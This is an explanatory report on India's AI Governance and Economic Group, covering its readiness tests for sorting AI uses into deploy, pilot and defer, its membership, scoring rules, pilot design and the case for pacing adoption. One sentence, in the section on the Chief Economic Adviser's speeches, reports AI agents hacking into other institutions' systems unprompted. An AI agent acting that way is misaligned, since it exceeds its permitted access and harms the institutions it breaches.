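# India's plan to sort AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer"

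## The order that created AIGEG

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) coordinates the Indian national government's policy on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, hereafter the IT ministry) created it on 13 April 2026, and ministers, senior civil servants and government advisers sit on it. Most of its duties are ones any coordinating body might have, such as looking for gaps in the law and aligning the work of ministries. The order that set it up, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), also gives it the unusual duty to "classify AI use cases into categories such as 'deploy', 'pilot' and 'defer'".

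The group is to sort AI uses by how ready India is for them, using four readiness tests: the data available, the skills people have, the legal frameworks in place, and the country's "capacity for labour adjustment". Labour adjustment is the movement of workers whose tasks change or vanish into other work, with or without help. The group also has to work with industry and others to "develop a roadmap for AI deployment over the next decade".

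The phrase "such as" makes the three labels only examples, so the group could add a fourth or rename them without going outside its mandate. The ministry did not define the labels, set a date for finishing the work, or call the roadmap phased, though a reader might assume from the labels that it is. The order would allow a plan that moved each use from "defer" to "pilot" to "deploy" as the country became ready, but also a ten-year forecast of which jobs AI is likely to change.

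### What a use case is

A use case is a particular job that people give to AI in a particular setting, such as screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis in public clinics. Using the same software in a private hospital, where a radiologist checks every image, is arguably a different use case, because the staff, the data and the consequences of a mistake all differ. "AI in medicine" is too broad to count as a use case.

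Chapter 14 of the Economic Survey 2025-26 (the finance ministry's yearly report on the economy, hereafter the Survey), *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, gives several Indian examples of AI use, including thermal imaging that helps to find breast cancer early in places with few specialists, software that detects leaks in Bengaluru's water system, and a trial of classroom monitoring in 18 classrooms across three schools in the city of Pimpri-Chinchwad. Officials seem to have had similar uses in mind for the new group. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that they expected it to steer most funding to a small number of use cases in healthcare, farming and education and to look for measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

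Because the group classifies uses, it does not have to judge a whole technology. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, and only some of them will be sensible in India today. For example, the Survey supports AI as a supplement for teachers and students but warns against students using it in place of their own critical thinking, even though the software could be the same in both cases.

### Readiness and harm

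Whether a country is ready for an AI use is a different question from how much harm the use could do. To judge readiness for the X-ray software, an official would ask whether clinics have enough digital images from Indian patients to test it on, whether staff can run it and notice when it goes wrong, whether the law settles who is responsible for a missed case, and what would happen to the people who read the images now. The potential harm depends on how badly a wrong result could hurt a patient, how many patients might get one, and whether anybody would catch the error in time.

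A country's readiness for an AI use can improve while the software stays the same, because clinics collect more data or Parliament passes a law. The possible harm depends much more on what the use does to people, although good safeguards reduce it. So "defer" implies "not yet", because a use that fails a readiness test this year may pass it in three years. An official who sorts by harm is more likely to attach conditions to a use or forbid it.

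The two questions overlap. The laws that a country lacks are often the ones that would protect people, so the legal test takes some account of harm in the readiness assessment. Labour adjustment also concerns a harm, the loss of work, but it falls on workers rather than on the patient or borrower whom the system assesses. None of the four tests directly covers how severe a harm could be. On the wording alone, a use with plentiful data, trained staff, settled law and few jobs at stake would pass, however badly a mistake might harm the person affected.

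The IT ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), hereafter the Guidelines, recommend developing a framework for assessing and classifying risk that suits Indian conditions and takes account of vulnerable groups. The order also directs the group to study emerging risks. India therefore has plans for two classifications, one by readiness and one by risk, and the ministry did not explain in the order how they fit together. A use could be classed as "deploy" in one and high-risk in the other.

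### The nine terms of reference

AIGEG has nine "terms of reference", the duties an Indian ministry sets out for a new body. The table lists them in shorter form, and its right-hand column gives the document in which each idea first appeared.

| | Duty | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinate AI policy among ministries, departments and sector regulators | Guidelines |
| 2 | Review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that firms answer for complying with Indian law | Guidelines |
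| 3 | Oversee national AI governance initiatives, public and private | Guidelines |
| 4 | Promote responsible innovation and useful deployment in key sectors | Guidelines |
| 5 | Study emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws | Guidelines |
| 6 | Develop and oversee India's strategy and position on AI governance | Guidelines |
| 7 | Draw up the ten-year roadmap with industry and others | Survey |
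| 8 | Classify use cases by readiness | Survey |
| 9 | Assess effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them | Survey |

The roadmap has to include assessments of which kinds of job AI will affect, where in the country the effects will concentrate, and how far AI will automate or augment work. Automation means AI takes over a task, while augmentation means a worker still does the task but gets more done with AI's help.

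The ministry took the first six duties from the Guidelines almost word for word. It edited the last three more freely. It shortened the Survey's top category, "deploy now", to "deploy". The Survey suggested that a new institution "may be empowered" to classify uses, and the ministry turned this into an instruction. The Survey also named four features of India's labour market that any assessment must respect: widespread informal work (jobs without contracts or social insurance), uneven skills, regional variation and limited safety nets. The order includes the first three but omits safety nets, which is odd because a large part of labour adjustment is whether workers can survive a period without pay.

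The order's most consequential omission is the purpose of the classification, which in the Survey was to pace the adoption of AI. There, the classification appears under the heading "Sequencing over Speed", next to a statement that the country should phase in AI as its institutions and supply of skills allow. The Survey treated calibrating the pace of adoption as one of the new institution's most urgent tasks, because firms might otherwise displace workers faster than the economy could absorb them. It also called for every major deployment to show a credible route to net social and economic benefit. The order includes none of this, so the group could use the classification to slow some uses down, or simply as a list of which projects to fund first.

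### Two proposals and one body

Different parts of government produced the Guidelines and the Survey, and the two documents propose different bodies. The IT ministry appointed a committee to draft the Guidelines in July 2025 and released them on 5 November, the date given in the *Summary of India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) from the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body. The committee recommended an AI Governance Group, a small, permanent body that would make decisions and coordinate policy across ministries, with a panel of experts to advise it.

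Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman tabled the Survey in Parliament on 29 January 2026, as Bhanote (2026) recorded in *Report Summary Economic Survey 2025-26*. The Survey described the planned governance group as a strong foundation. It also proposed an AI Economic Council, which would match AI deployment to the country's education, training and labour market. The council was to be "separate from the Governance Council", which in context can only mean the IT ministry's group.

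In April the IT ministry gave both jobs to one body and put both into its name. It dated the order 13 April and announced the group on 16 April, in a statement that Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* covers. (Some accounts wrongly give 13 April as the day of the announcement.) According to the ministry's press release, which The Manufacturing Frontier reprinted as *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, the group "gives formal effect" to the recommendations of both documents. The group does take on the tasks they recommended, but the Survey recommended keeping the two jobs separate, and the release contains no reason for combining them.

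There is a reasonable case for a single body, since two councils drawn from the same small circle of officials, with no rule about whose view prevails, could easily have sent ministries contradictory instructions. The drawback is that AIGEG must both promote the deployment of AI in key sectors and decide which deployments should wait. A separate economic council could have argued for waiting from outside, and in public. AIGEG is led by the IT ministry, whose role, according to the Guidelines, is to promote the adoption of AI. Advocates of waiting now have to persuade the group from within, so its membership matters a great deal.

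### The ten members

The order lists the members by office:

- the Minister of Electronics and Information Technology, as chair
- the Minister of State (a junior minister) in the same ministry, as vice chair
- the Principal Scientific Adviser to the government
- the Chief Economic Adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the Secretary of the Department of Telecommunications
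- the Secretary of the Department of Economic Affairs, which is part of the finance ministry
- the Secretary of the Department of Science and Technology
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat
- the Secretary of the IT ministry, as member convener

A secretary here is a department's most senior civil servant. The chair is Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, who also runs the railways ministry and the information and broadcasting ministry. The vice chair is Jitin Prasada. Vaishnaw approved the order that created the group.

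The Guidelines suggested a somewhat different membership in an illustrative list, with the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair and the home and external affairs ministries and many regulators as members. The IT ministry made its own minister the chair, left out those ministries and regulators, and added the Chief Economic Adviser, the Department of Economic Affairs and the security secretariat. The Chief Economic Adviser matters most for the classification because the adviser's office writes the Survey, so the adviser is likely to defend the idea of sorting uses by readiness.

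In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Nadkarni was quick to call the regulators' absence a notable gap, mentioning the telecoms, competition, data protection, banking and securities authorities. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, says that under the arrangement regulators keep their roles in their own domains. The two accounts are compatible, because the central bank still supervises how banks use AI but has no seat when the group discusses whether a banking use is ready.

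AIGEG has no members from the ministries of labour, skill development or education, although two of the four readiness tests concern skills and labour adjustment. It also has none from the health and agriculture ministries, although officials have named both fields as likely areas for the first funded uses. The group can consult these ministries, and its first duty is to coordinate policy among them, but the order contains no procedure for doing so.

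### The expert committee

A second order of 13 April, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), created the panel that advises AIGEG. The ministry announced TPEC as a standing body on 18 April, in a release that FinTech BizNews carried as *TPEC To Support India's AI Governance Architecture* (2026). AIGEG sets the direction and coordinates policy, and TPEC gives it technical and policy advice.

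The Secretary of the IT ministry chairs TPEC and is also AIGEG's convener. S. Krishnan still held the post on 31 October 2026, when he launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). TPEC has five other members. Two are academics, B. Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three represent industry bodies, which are NASSCOM for software and services companies, the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT for hardware manufacturers. Trade unions have no representative, and neither academic sits on the committee as a labour economist.

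TPEC's six terms of reference follow the Guidelines closely. The committee is to lend AIGEG its expertise, brief it on matters of national importance, report on new AI capabilities, identify risks and regulatory gaps, follow policy abroad, and advise on India's diplomacy on AI governance. Throughout this second order, the ministry mistakenly calls the parent body the "AI Governance Group", its name before the merger. The terms fit the old name, since they cover only the governance half of AIGEG's work and leave out the economic half, including readiness, jobs and the sorting of use cases.

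AIGEG may still ask TPEC for such advice, since TPEC's duty to lend expertise is broad. Another possible source is India's AI Safety Institute, a new body for research and testing, which the Guidelines suggest should do forecasting research on AI's effects, including those on labour. The ministry did not mention the institute in either of the April orders.

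## How AI uses could be sorted into deploy, pilot and defer

AIGEG has to use four readiness tests to give each AI use one of three labels, but the IT ministry's order includes no method for doing so. Tech Observer's news article *Centre forms AI governance body to assess job impact, frame policy* interprets "deploy" as ready for adoption, "pilot" as needing limited testing, and "defer" as meaning that the law, data or skills are not yet adequate. The article omits labour adjustment, which the ministry included among the reasons for deferring a use.

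### Technology readiness levels

Engineers already have a well-known scale for rating readiness, called technology readiness levels, which grew out of work at NASA in the 1970s. It has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic scientific principle. By level 6, a prototype has worked in a realistic setting, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in real operations. Each level depends on whether a particular demonstration has taken place, so two assessors with the same evidence should reach similar ratings.

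The scale rates only the technology, but AIGEG has to judge whether the country is ready for it. Suppose American banks use an automated call-centre agent every day, which puts it at level 9. An Indian official would then know that the software works somewhere, but not whether it understands callers in Kerala, whether the bank's staff can tell when it is wrong, who pays for a mistaken transfer, or what happens to the people who used to answer the phones. A strict assessor could demand proof that it works in Indian conditions, which would cover much of the data test and some of the skills test, but the scale would still leave out law and labour adjustment. A country can also become less ready, for example when trained staff leave or a recession eliminates the vacancies that displaced workers might have filled.

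### Data

For the data test, officials would have to measure how well the data behind a system covers the people who will use it, including the languages they speak. For example, a voice service that advises farmers is unlikely to answer a question correctly if it transcribes the question wrongly. The standard measure of transcription errors is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said.

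Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, tested 14 speech recognition systems on unscripted phone conversations among 36,691 speakers of 15 Indian languages. A system from the Indian company Sarvam did best overall. Its error rate was 5% in Hindi but 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili, two north Indian languages with many speakers and little training data. Developers often treat a 20% error rate as the limit for practical use, and no system stayed below it in every language. An agency that picked the best system for each language would have exceeded the limit only in Maithili.

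Averages for a whole language hide a lot of variation. Bhogale and colleagues mapped the average error of four systems by district and found that it ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. For Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region, error rates were 55% to 65%.

Farmers' questions seem to be even harder to transcribe. Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, used 10,934 recordings of real questions to Farmer.Chat, an advice service. The lowest error rates were 16.2% for Hindi, 33.2% for Telugu and 35.1% for Odia. Older software and stricter scoring of spelling variants probably explain part of the gap between these figures and those of Bhogale and colleagues. But the recordings also contained specialised vocabulary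 and other people talking in the background. One error turned *gehun* (wheat) into *gaon* (village).

The choice of measure matters too. Chandrashekar and colleagues also calculated a weighted error rate, in which the name of a crop or pest counts four times as much as an ordinary word. For Odia, the unweighted error rates were 35.1% for Microsoft's system and 35.8% for Sarvam's, but the weighted rates were 29.8% and 43.3%. An official who looked only at the unweighted rates would have missed a large difference in how useful the two systems were to farmers.

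Because of this unevenness, a service may be ready in one language long before another. Bharat-VISTAAR, a national farm-advice service, started in Hindi and English in February 2026, with regional languages to follow, according to NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*. Telangana's state government moved to offer it in Telugu that November, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

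### Skills

The skills test covers the staff who run a system and those who check it. The Survey describes portable AI devices that screen for oral cancer at primary health centres and outreach camps in eastern India. To run one, a health worker has to take a usable image and refer the right patients. Training records are a fair guide to whether enough workers can do this.

It is harder to measure whether anyone can check the results. Officials could test this by slipping in cases where they know the true diagnosis and the software gets it wrong, then counting how often staff overrule it. If staff catch two of 20 such errors, they aren't really supervising the device, even if all of them have certificates.

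These devices are most valuable where specialists are scarce, but those places also have the fewest people able to notice a mistake. If AIGEG applied the skills test clinic by clinic, it could therefore defer AI where patients need it most. A specialist in a distant city could instead review all the suspicious images and a sample of the rest. In that case, officials should measure the hours of specialist time available per thousand screenings.

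Low scores on this test would probably be common. OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* lists skills gaps among the problems that all functions of government share.

### Law

For the law test, officials would ask who is liable when a system fails and whether data law allows the system to operate as planned. Suppose software in a public clinic reads the chest X-ray of a patient with tuberculosis as healthy. The developer, the state health department and the doctor who signed the report could each blame the others. An assessor would look for a statute, court ruling or contract that settles who pays, then check whether a patient could get compensation in practice.

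Officials would also have to work out whether the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets a developer use the X-ray to test or improve the software without fresh consent, since the clinic took it to treat the patient. The answer may change, because the Survey recommends building on that act with finer categories of data, based on sensitivity and economic use.

The ministry's phrase "legal frameworks" is also ambiguous. A clear law might ban a use outright, in which case the country isn't ready to deploy it. A sensible scorer would therefore check both whether the law allows the use and whether it settles who is responsible.

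This score could change more abruptly than the other three. In April Aryan reported that AIGEG was set to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers. By October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He announced on 8 October that a consultation paper would appear within a month. It was still delayed on 6 December, when the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A consultation paper is several steps from a statute, so officials would do better to score current law and rescore it if Parliament acts.

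### Labour adjustment

To score labour adjustment, officials would need to know how many people an AI use would put out of work, where they live, what other work they could do, how long retraining would take, and what they would live on in the meantime. Automated call-centre agents are an obvious example because they could take over most of what some workers do.

The Survey recommends mapping skilled jobs outside offices that employers struggle to fill, and where those jobs are. Its examples include nursing, care of the elderly, physiotherapy and advanced electrical work. Many of these jobs could eventually absorb displaced workers, but the Survey notes that several have long apprenticeships, and a call-centre worker cannot become a nurse in six months. A simple count of vacancies would therefore overstate the country's capacity to adjust. A better count would include only the jobs that displaced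 workers could reach within about a year, at similar pay, without moving across the country.

Officials also cannot score labour adjustment one use at a time. If a city had 10,000 suitable vacancies and three AI uses would each displace 8,000 workers, each use would pass on its own, but together they would leave 24,000 people competing for 10,000 jobs. AIGEG would need to keep a running total for each region and lower the scores of later uses as the vacancies filled up. These scores would depend on forecasts of job losses, which may be badly wrong.

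### What the ministry left open

Even with good measurements, AIGEG would have to settle seven matters that the ministry left out of the order:

- How broadly to define a use. "Voice advice for farmers" could be one entry or a dozen, and Hindi speakers in Bihar would get a very different data score from Odia speakers in Odisha. Broad definitions hide weak spots, while narrow ones produce an unmanageable list. *AI Governance for Business* (2026), a British report, contains a framework for describing AI use cases in a consistent format, which AIGEG could adapt.
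- Who gives the scores. AIGEG's members are probably too senior to do it themselves, TPEC has no labour economist, and companies have an obvious interest in scoring their own products highly. Outside testers could do part of the work. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) covers the launch of an independent platform for testing AI on Indian languages, scripts and legal reasoning. One of its two founders, AI4Bharat at IIT Madras, also builds speech recognition software, so AIGEG would want a second opinion on that.
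- Where to put the thresholds. An error rate of 20% may be tolerable when a farmer asks about tomorrow's weather, and dangerous when the farmer asks how much pesticide to mix.
- How to combine the four scores into one label.
- When to review a score. Speech recognition can improve within months, while a new supply of nurses takes years. A fixed annual review would be too slow for some tests and pointless for others, so AIGEG might also let certain events trigger one, such as a new law or a major new model.
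- Whether to publish the results. The Survey calls for companies to publish impact assessments of high-risk deployments, and describes publication of safety evaluations as "a non-negotiable condition". The ministry set no similar rule for AIGEG's own scores. Without publication, outsiders could not spot a mistake.
- Whether anyone can appeal. A start-up might object to "defer", and a trade union might object to "deploy". Each would need to see the scores, and to have somebody other than the original scorer hear the objection.

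### A scored example

The rule for combining test scores can completely change the outcome. The example below is invented, and its scores are not estimates of India's readiness. Each test is scored from 0 to 3, where 0 means that almost nothing is in place, 1 that there are serious gaps, 2 that there is enough for careful use, and 3 that no important gap remains.

| Invented example | Data | Skills | Law | Labour | Average | Label by average | Lowest score | Label by lowest score |
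|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice advice for farmers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | Deploy | 2 | Deploy |
| Automated call-centre agents | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | Pilot | 0 | Defer |
| AI reading of chest X-rays | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | Pilot | 1 | Pilot |

Under the averaging rule, a use with an average score of 2.25 or more gets "deploy", one with at least 1.25 gets "pilot", and anything lower gets "defer". Under the lowest-score rule, a use gets "deploy" if its lowest score on any test is 2 or more, "pilot" if it is 1 and "defer" if it is 0. The two rules give the same results for farm advice and X-rays but different results for call centres.

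Averaging lets a strong result on one test make up for a weak result on another. The call-centre agents and the X-ray software both average 2.0, although the X-ray software lacks trained staff and the call-centre agents would leave workers with no other jobs to move to. If Parliament cleared up the remaining legal doubts about automated agents, the call-centre agents' law score would rise to 3 and their average to 2.25, which would move them up to "deploy" with a labour score of 0. Under the lowest-score rule, they would stay at "defer" until the workers' prospects improved.

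AIGEG could also use the lowest of the data, skills and law scores, and deal with jobs separately through the transition plans that the order already requires. Tech Observer's reading of "defer" comes close to this. Under this rule, the call-centre agents' lowest score would be 2, so they would get "deploy". The same four scores can therefore produce any of the three labels, depending on the rule.

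In choosing a rule, AIGEG would decide how much job loss to accept in return for the benefits of AI. People who expect cheaper services to create new work fairly quickly have reason to prefer averaging, or to leave jobs out of the label altogether. Those who expect displaced workers to end up in worse jobs, or none, will want the labour test to act as a veto. Better data about call centres would help both groups predict what will happen, but they could agree on the prediction and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the job losses.

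Both rules also have technical weaknesses. To average the scores, officials have to assume that one point of legal clarity is worth the same as one point of labour adjustment, and that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. The lowest-score rule avoids the first assumption but makes scoring mistakes matter more. Suppose a use deserves exactly 2 on all four tests, and each score has an independent 10% chance of being one point too low. The chance that at least one score is too low, and the use wrongly misses "deploy", is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The rule also allows a low score on labour adjustment alone to keep a use out of "deploy", although labour adjustment is probably the hardest of the four to measure.

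### What a pilot needs

Two of the three uses in the example get "pilot" under averaging, and a cautious group might well give most uses that label. The label is only useful if pilots lead to decisions. The OECD found that many government uses of AI are still experiments or pilots, which it took as a sign that governments may have difficulty moving to full use. It also lists demonstrating results as a common problem.

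To show that AI made a difference, a pilot needs a comparison group of similar people or places without the system. The Survey reports that during the classroom-monitoring trial in Pimpri-Chinchwad, students became more engaged, teachers more focused and school heads better able to supervise, but it mentions no comparison group. Teachers who know they are being watched may work harder for a few months even if the software doesn't help.

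The trial was also small, even more so than the number of pupils suggests. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so their results tend to be similar. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of pupils by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ measures how alike classmates' results are, from 0 to 1. For illustration, if each of the 18 classes had 30 pupils and ρ were 0.2, the divisor would be 6.8, and the 540 pupils would provide about as much information as 79 pupils whose results were independent.

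Officials could test voice advice for farmers by drawing lots to decide which villages get the service this year and which get it next year. They should draw lots for whole villages rather than individual farmers, because a farmer who gets good advice is likely to pass it on to neighbours. The villages that wait would serve as the comparison group.

Officials should also choose which outcome to measure before the pilot starts. Otherwise they can search through dozens of measures afterwards and report whichever one improved. For farmers, the outcome might be income per hectare at harvest, or how often they bought the right treatment for a pest. Downloads are much easier to count. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports that people downloaded MahaVISTAAR, a farm-advice chatbot in Maharashtra, more than 3 million times within a few months, and treats this as proof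 that farmers and frontline staff are eager for such advice. The downloads are reasonable evidence of demand, but they don't show whether the advice was right or whether anyone's crop did better.

The outcome a pilot measures should match the test that kept the use out of "deploy". In the invented example, the X-ray software scores lowest on skills, so its pilot should measure how often clinic staff catch the software's mistakes. A pilot that measured only the software's accuracy could succeed and still leave AIGEG not knowing whether staff can catch those mistakes.

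Finally, a pilot needs a rule, written in advance, for when to stop and when to scale up. For the X-ray software, officials might stop if clinics using it missed more tuberculosis cases than the comparison clinics by some agreed margin, and expand if they missed fewer and staff caught most of the planted errors. They should also decide in advance when to check the results. If a system has no effect, a team that tests the data five times at the usual 5% significance level has roughly a 14% chance of finding an apparent effect at least once. The pilot also needs a closing date, because without one it can run for years and become a deployment without anyone having approved it.

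Pilots are least informative about how workers fare after losing their jobs. If one firm tries automated agents and 200 people lose their jobs, most of them may find similar work at other call centres nearby. If every firm in the city then does the same, those other jobs disappear too. A pilot could usefully track the 200 workers' pay for a year, but a good result would not show that 20,000 workers could find new jobs in the city.

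## The case for pacing AI by readiness and jobs

The readiness tests come from an argument about how fast India should adopt AI. V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Chief Economic Adviser, whose office writes the Survey, wants India to adopt it, but at a pace that gives workers time to adjust. Elsewhere, many calls for a slowdown come from people who fear that very powerful AI could threaten humanity. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) see wider adoption and its consequences as the more immediate concern for India, which is not yet developing the most advanced AI.

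### Why speed matters

The Survey first argues that, with AI, money spent on software and computers buys more output relative to money spent on wages than it used to, especially in white-collar services. Firms there therefore have a reason to replace workers in the tasks that AI does well, most of which are in the lower-value parts of the service sector.

If many firms adopt AI at once, they may displace workers faster than the economy can absorb them. But firms that put off AI to protect jobs may get stuck at low productivity, earning too little to invest or raise wages. According to the Survey, the challenge is therefore "not whether to adopt AI, but how to pace its diffusion".

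An invented example shows why speed can matter even when the total number of lost jobs stays the same. Suppose AI will eventually take over 3 million jobs, and the economy can find new work for 300,000 displaced people a year. If firms automate the jobs evenly over ten years, everyone they displace finds work. If they do it in three years, they displace a million people a year, and 2.1 million are out of work by the end of the third year. The economy needs another seven years to find them all jobs. Over the ten years, displaced workers spend a combined 10.5 million years out of work.

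On the slower path, firms wait an average of 3.5 years longer to automate each job. Across 3 million jobs, that also comes to 10.5 million years, because each year of waiting keeps one person in work who would otherwise have been idle. The firm loses the wages it could have saved, but the country loses much less because the displaced worker would have produced nothing in the meantime. In economists' terms, a wage overstates the true cost of someone's time when that person has no other job to go to.

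This is probably the best economic reason for pacing, although the Survey doesn't spell it out. It depends on two assumptions. One is that the software does the job about as well as the worker did. If it does the job much better, customers also lose out by waiting. The other is that the supply of new jobs doesn't depend on AI. If cheaper services leave people with more money to spend on other things, faster adoption would create some of the new jobs itself.

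The case for pacing is weaker for exports. The Survey warns that foreign firms may no longer need India's IT industry to do much of their work. AIGEG might persuade an Indian company to hold off on automated coding, but it can't stop an American bank from cancelling its contract with that company and using AI itself, and the Indian workers would lose their jobs anyway. Pacing makes more sense for services that Indian firms sell mainly to Indians, such as banking and insurance.

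### Why India is more exposed

Displaced workers in India would compete with many other people for jobs. Nageswaran told business leaders that the country needs eight million additional jobs a year and cautioned them against deploying too much AI at the expense of labour, according to Outlook Business' *CEA Nageswaran Urges India Inc to Balance AI Ambitions* (2025). He expects this need to last 10 to 15 years, The Hans India's *AI shift poses new risks as India faces massive job crunch* reports. After that, India will lose its "demographic dividend", the economic advantage of having a large share of its people of working age.

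Informal work and thin safety nets make the problem worse. Few Indians can afford to stay unemployed for long, so someone who loses an office job may start driving a delivery scooter within weeks. The unemployment rate would barely change, but the worker's income could fall by half. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could miss much of the damage.

Nageswaran's office made a similar case in the previous year's Survey. It described AI's effect on jobs as a bigger issue for India because of the country's size and low income per head, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Warns that India's Labour Market Faces a Greater Threat* (2025). It also warned companies that if they introduced AI without regard for jobs, ethics and society, governments would come under strong pressure to regulate.

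The Survey for 2025-26 describes the early evidence on jobs, mostly from the United States and Denmark, as somewhat reassuring in the near term, and it doesn't claim that mass job losses have begun. Its concern is about the longer term. In past waves of automation, machines tended to help workers at first, because lower prices brought in more customers. Once the market was saturated, firms that got more output from each worker needed fewer workers. An employment model in the same chapter, based on American service industries, is consistent with an early stage of that pattern.

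If the pattern holds, India has to prepare before the losses appear, because training takes years. This is a reasonable argument for starting to train people now, but a weaker one for delaying any particular AI use, since nobody knows when the second stage will begin.

### The adviser's speeches

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Nageswaran called for both caution and swift action. He warned that rapid change without careful, calibrated action could cause social and economic instability, according to Business Standard's *AI progress will not happen by 'drift', needs urgency* (2026). Outlook Business' *AI Will Determine India's Future of Growth, Social Stability* (2026) reports that he also said India could become the first large society in which abundant labour and machine intelligence reinforce each other, but that the window for this was "not indefinite".

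The two messages are compatible if India moves quickly on training and slowly on replacing workers. Deferring an AI use helps little unless someone uses the extra time to train people or create jobs for them.

He has also suggested where the jobs might be. Earlier that month he named care work, health professions, tourist guiding and the creative industries as fields that can function independently of AI, according to NDTV (2026). Care work and guiding are plausible choices, because customers want a person there. The creative industries look much less safe, since AI already produces text, images and video. The Tribune's *AI can be more disruptive*, a report on an interview he gave in June, lists content creation among the fields where AI is raising concerns.

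Prokerala's *AI could pose major challenge to management education by replacing entry-level work* (2026) reports that in September he turned to entry-level jobs, which have long served as apprenticeships and which AI may eliminate. Losing that training is a stronger reason for government to get involved than job losses alone. A firm saves money by not hiring trainees, and it can hope that some other firm will train the experienced staff it will need in ten years. If every firm reasons this way, nobody does the training. AI may also increase demand for roles that require experience, according to the Survey. The Survey's remedy is an "earn-and-learn" scheme, in which pupils could start paid placements from class 11, at about 16, and count them towards a degree.

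Some of his remarks weaken the case for pacing. In the June interview he said there was "far too much fear and far too little information" about the threat from AI. He pointed out that people had expected computers and cash machines to eliminate jobs, but that these had raised productivity and created new kinds of work. He said AI is helping professionals in radiology and some other fields rather than fully replacing them. He still thought AI could be more disruptive than earlier technologies because it affects both cognitive and skill-based jobs. He thought its effect on employment would depend on how fast and widely it spreads.

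A cautious official could accept all of this and still favour pacing, because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A firm that waits a year can usually buy better software later, often at a lower price. A 45-year-old who loses a skilled job may never earn as much again. The Survey also lists learning from other countries' mistakes as an advantage of adopting late, although its examples are energy-intensive computing and heavy financial commitments rather than lost jobs. But waiting can also be hard to undo if a firm loses its customers to a rival that adopts AI sooner.

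He has reasons for caution besides jobs. In August he told the financial sector to strengthen its security before using AI at scale, citing cases of AI agents hacking into other institutions' systems unprompted, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI safeguards before adoption* (2026). That advice is about preventing harm, and it would apply even if AI displaced no bank workers. By October he was warning of five economic risks from AI, including its effects on jobs, human capability, data-centre debt and public finances, as the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported.

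### The five principles

Box XIV.5 of the Survey proposes the AI Economic Council and gives it five principles. The table compares these principles with the April 2026 order.

| Principle | What the Survey asks for | What the order contains |
|---|---|---|
| Human Primacy and Economic Purpose | Every major deployment or policy proposal must show a credible route to net social and economic benefit | A duty to promote "beneficial deployment", with no test of benefit |
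| Labour-Market Sensitivity by Design | Assessments of job effects in advance, with mitigation and transition plans | Both, but no mention of limited safety nets |
| Sequencing over Speed | Adoption in phases, as institutions and skills allow, with uses classed as "deploy now", "pilot" or "defer" | The classification, but not the phasing |
| Co-evolution of Technology and Human Capital | Equal standing for skills policy and technology policy, with education reform and retraining | Skills as a readiness test, and transition plans that could include retraining |
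| Public Interest Safeguards and Ethical Non-Negotiables | Strict lines on surveillance misuse, worker monitoring, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions | A duty to study emerging risks, with no strict lines |

Under "Sequencing over Speed", the IT ministry made sorting AI uses mandatory instead of optional, but dropped the phasing that the sorting was meant to support. AIGEG therefore has a clearer instruction to sort AI uses than the council would have had, but the reason for doing so is less clear.

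Under the Survey's first principle, whoever proposes a major deployment has to show that it would do some good, for example by creating jobs or improving a public service. The order drops that principle and requires only that a use suit the country's data, skills, laws and labour market. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with software in a city with plenty of other jobs. The software could pass all four readiness tests even if customers got the same service at the same price and the insurer kept all the savings. The first principle would have required the insurer to show some wider benefit.

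However, the loss may be smaller than it looks, because the first principle doesn't define a "major" deployment or say how to calculate net benefit. Most companies could hire a consultant to forecast a net benefit.

The loss of the fourth principle is more serious. AIGEG has to check whether India has the skills for a given AI use, but the order contains no instruction to improve them. A use could stay at "defer" for years because too few people had the training, and nobody would be responsible for training more.

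Without the fifth principle, the group has no fixed limits on what employers may do with AI. Software that scores call-centre workers on every pause and keystroke could easily get a "deploy" label if the law allowed it, because it puts few people out of work and needs little training to use. The ministry also left out a longer list of uses to restrict, which appears elsewhere in the Survey's chapter.

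A strict rule on worker monitoring would have needed a careful definition, because the Survey treats such monitoring inconsistently. It praises the classroom-monitoring trial in Pimpri-Chinchwad partly for making teachers more accountable. The trial was mainly meant to track pupils' learning, but it arguably monitored teachers as workers too.

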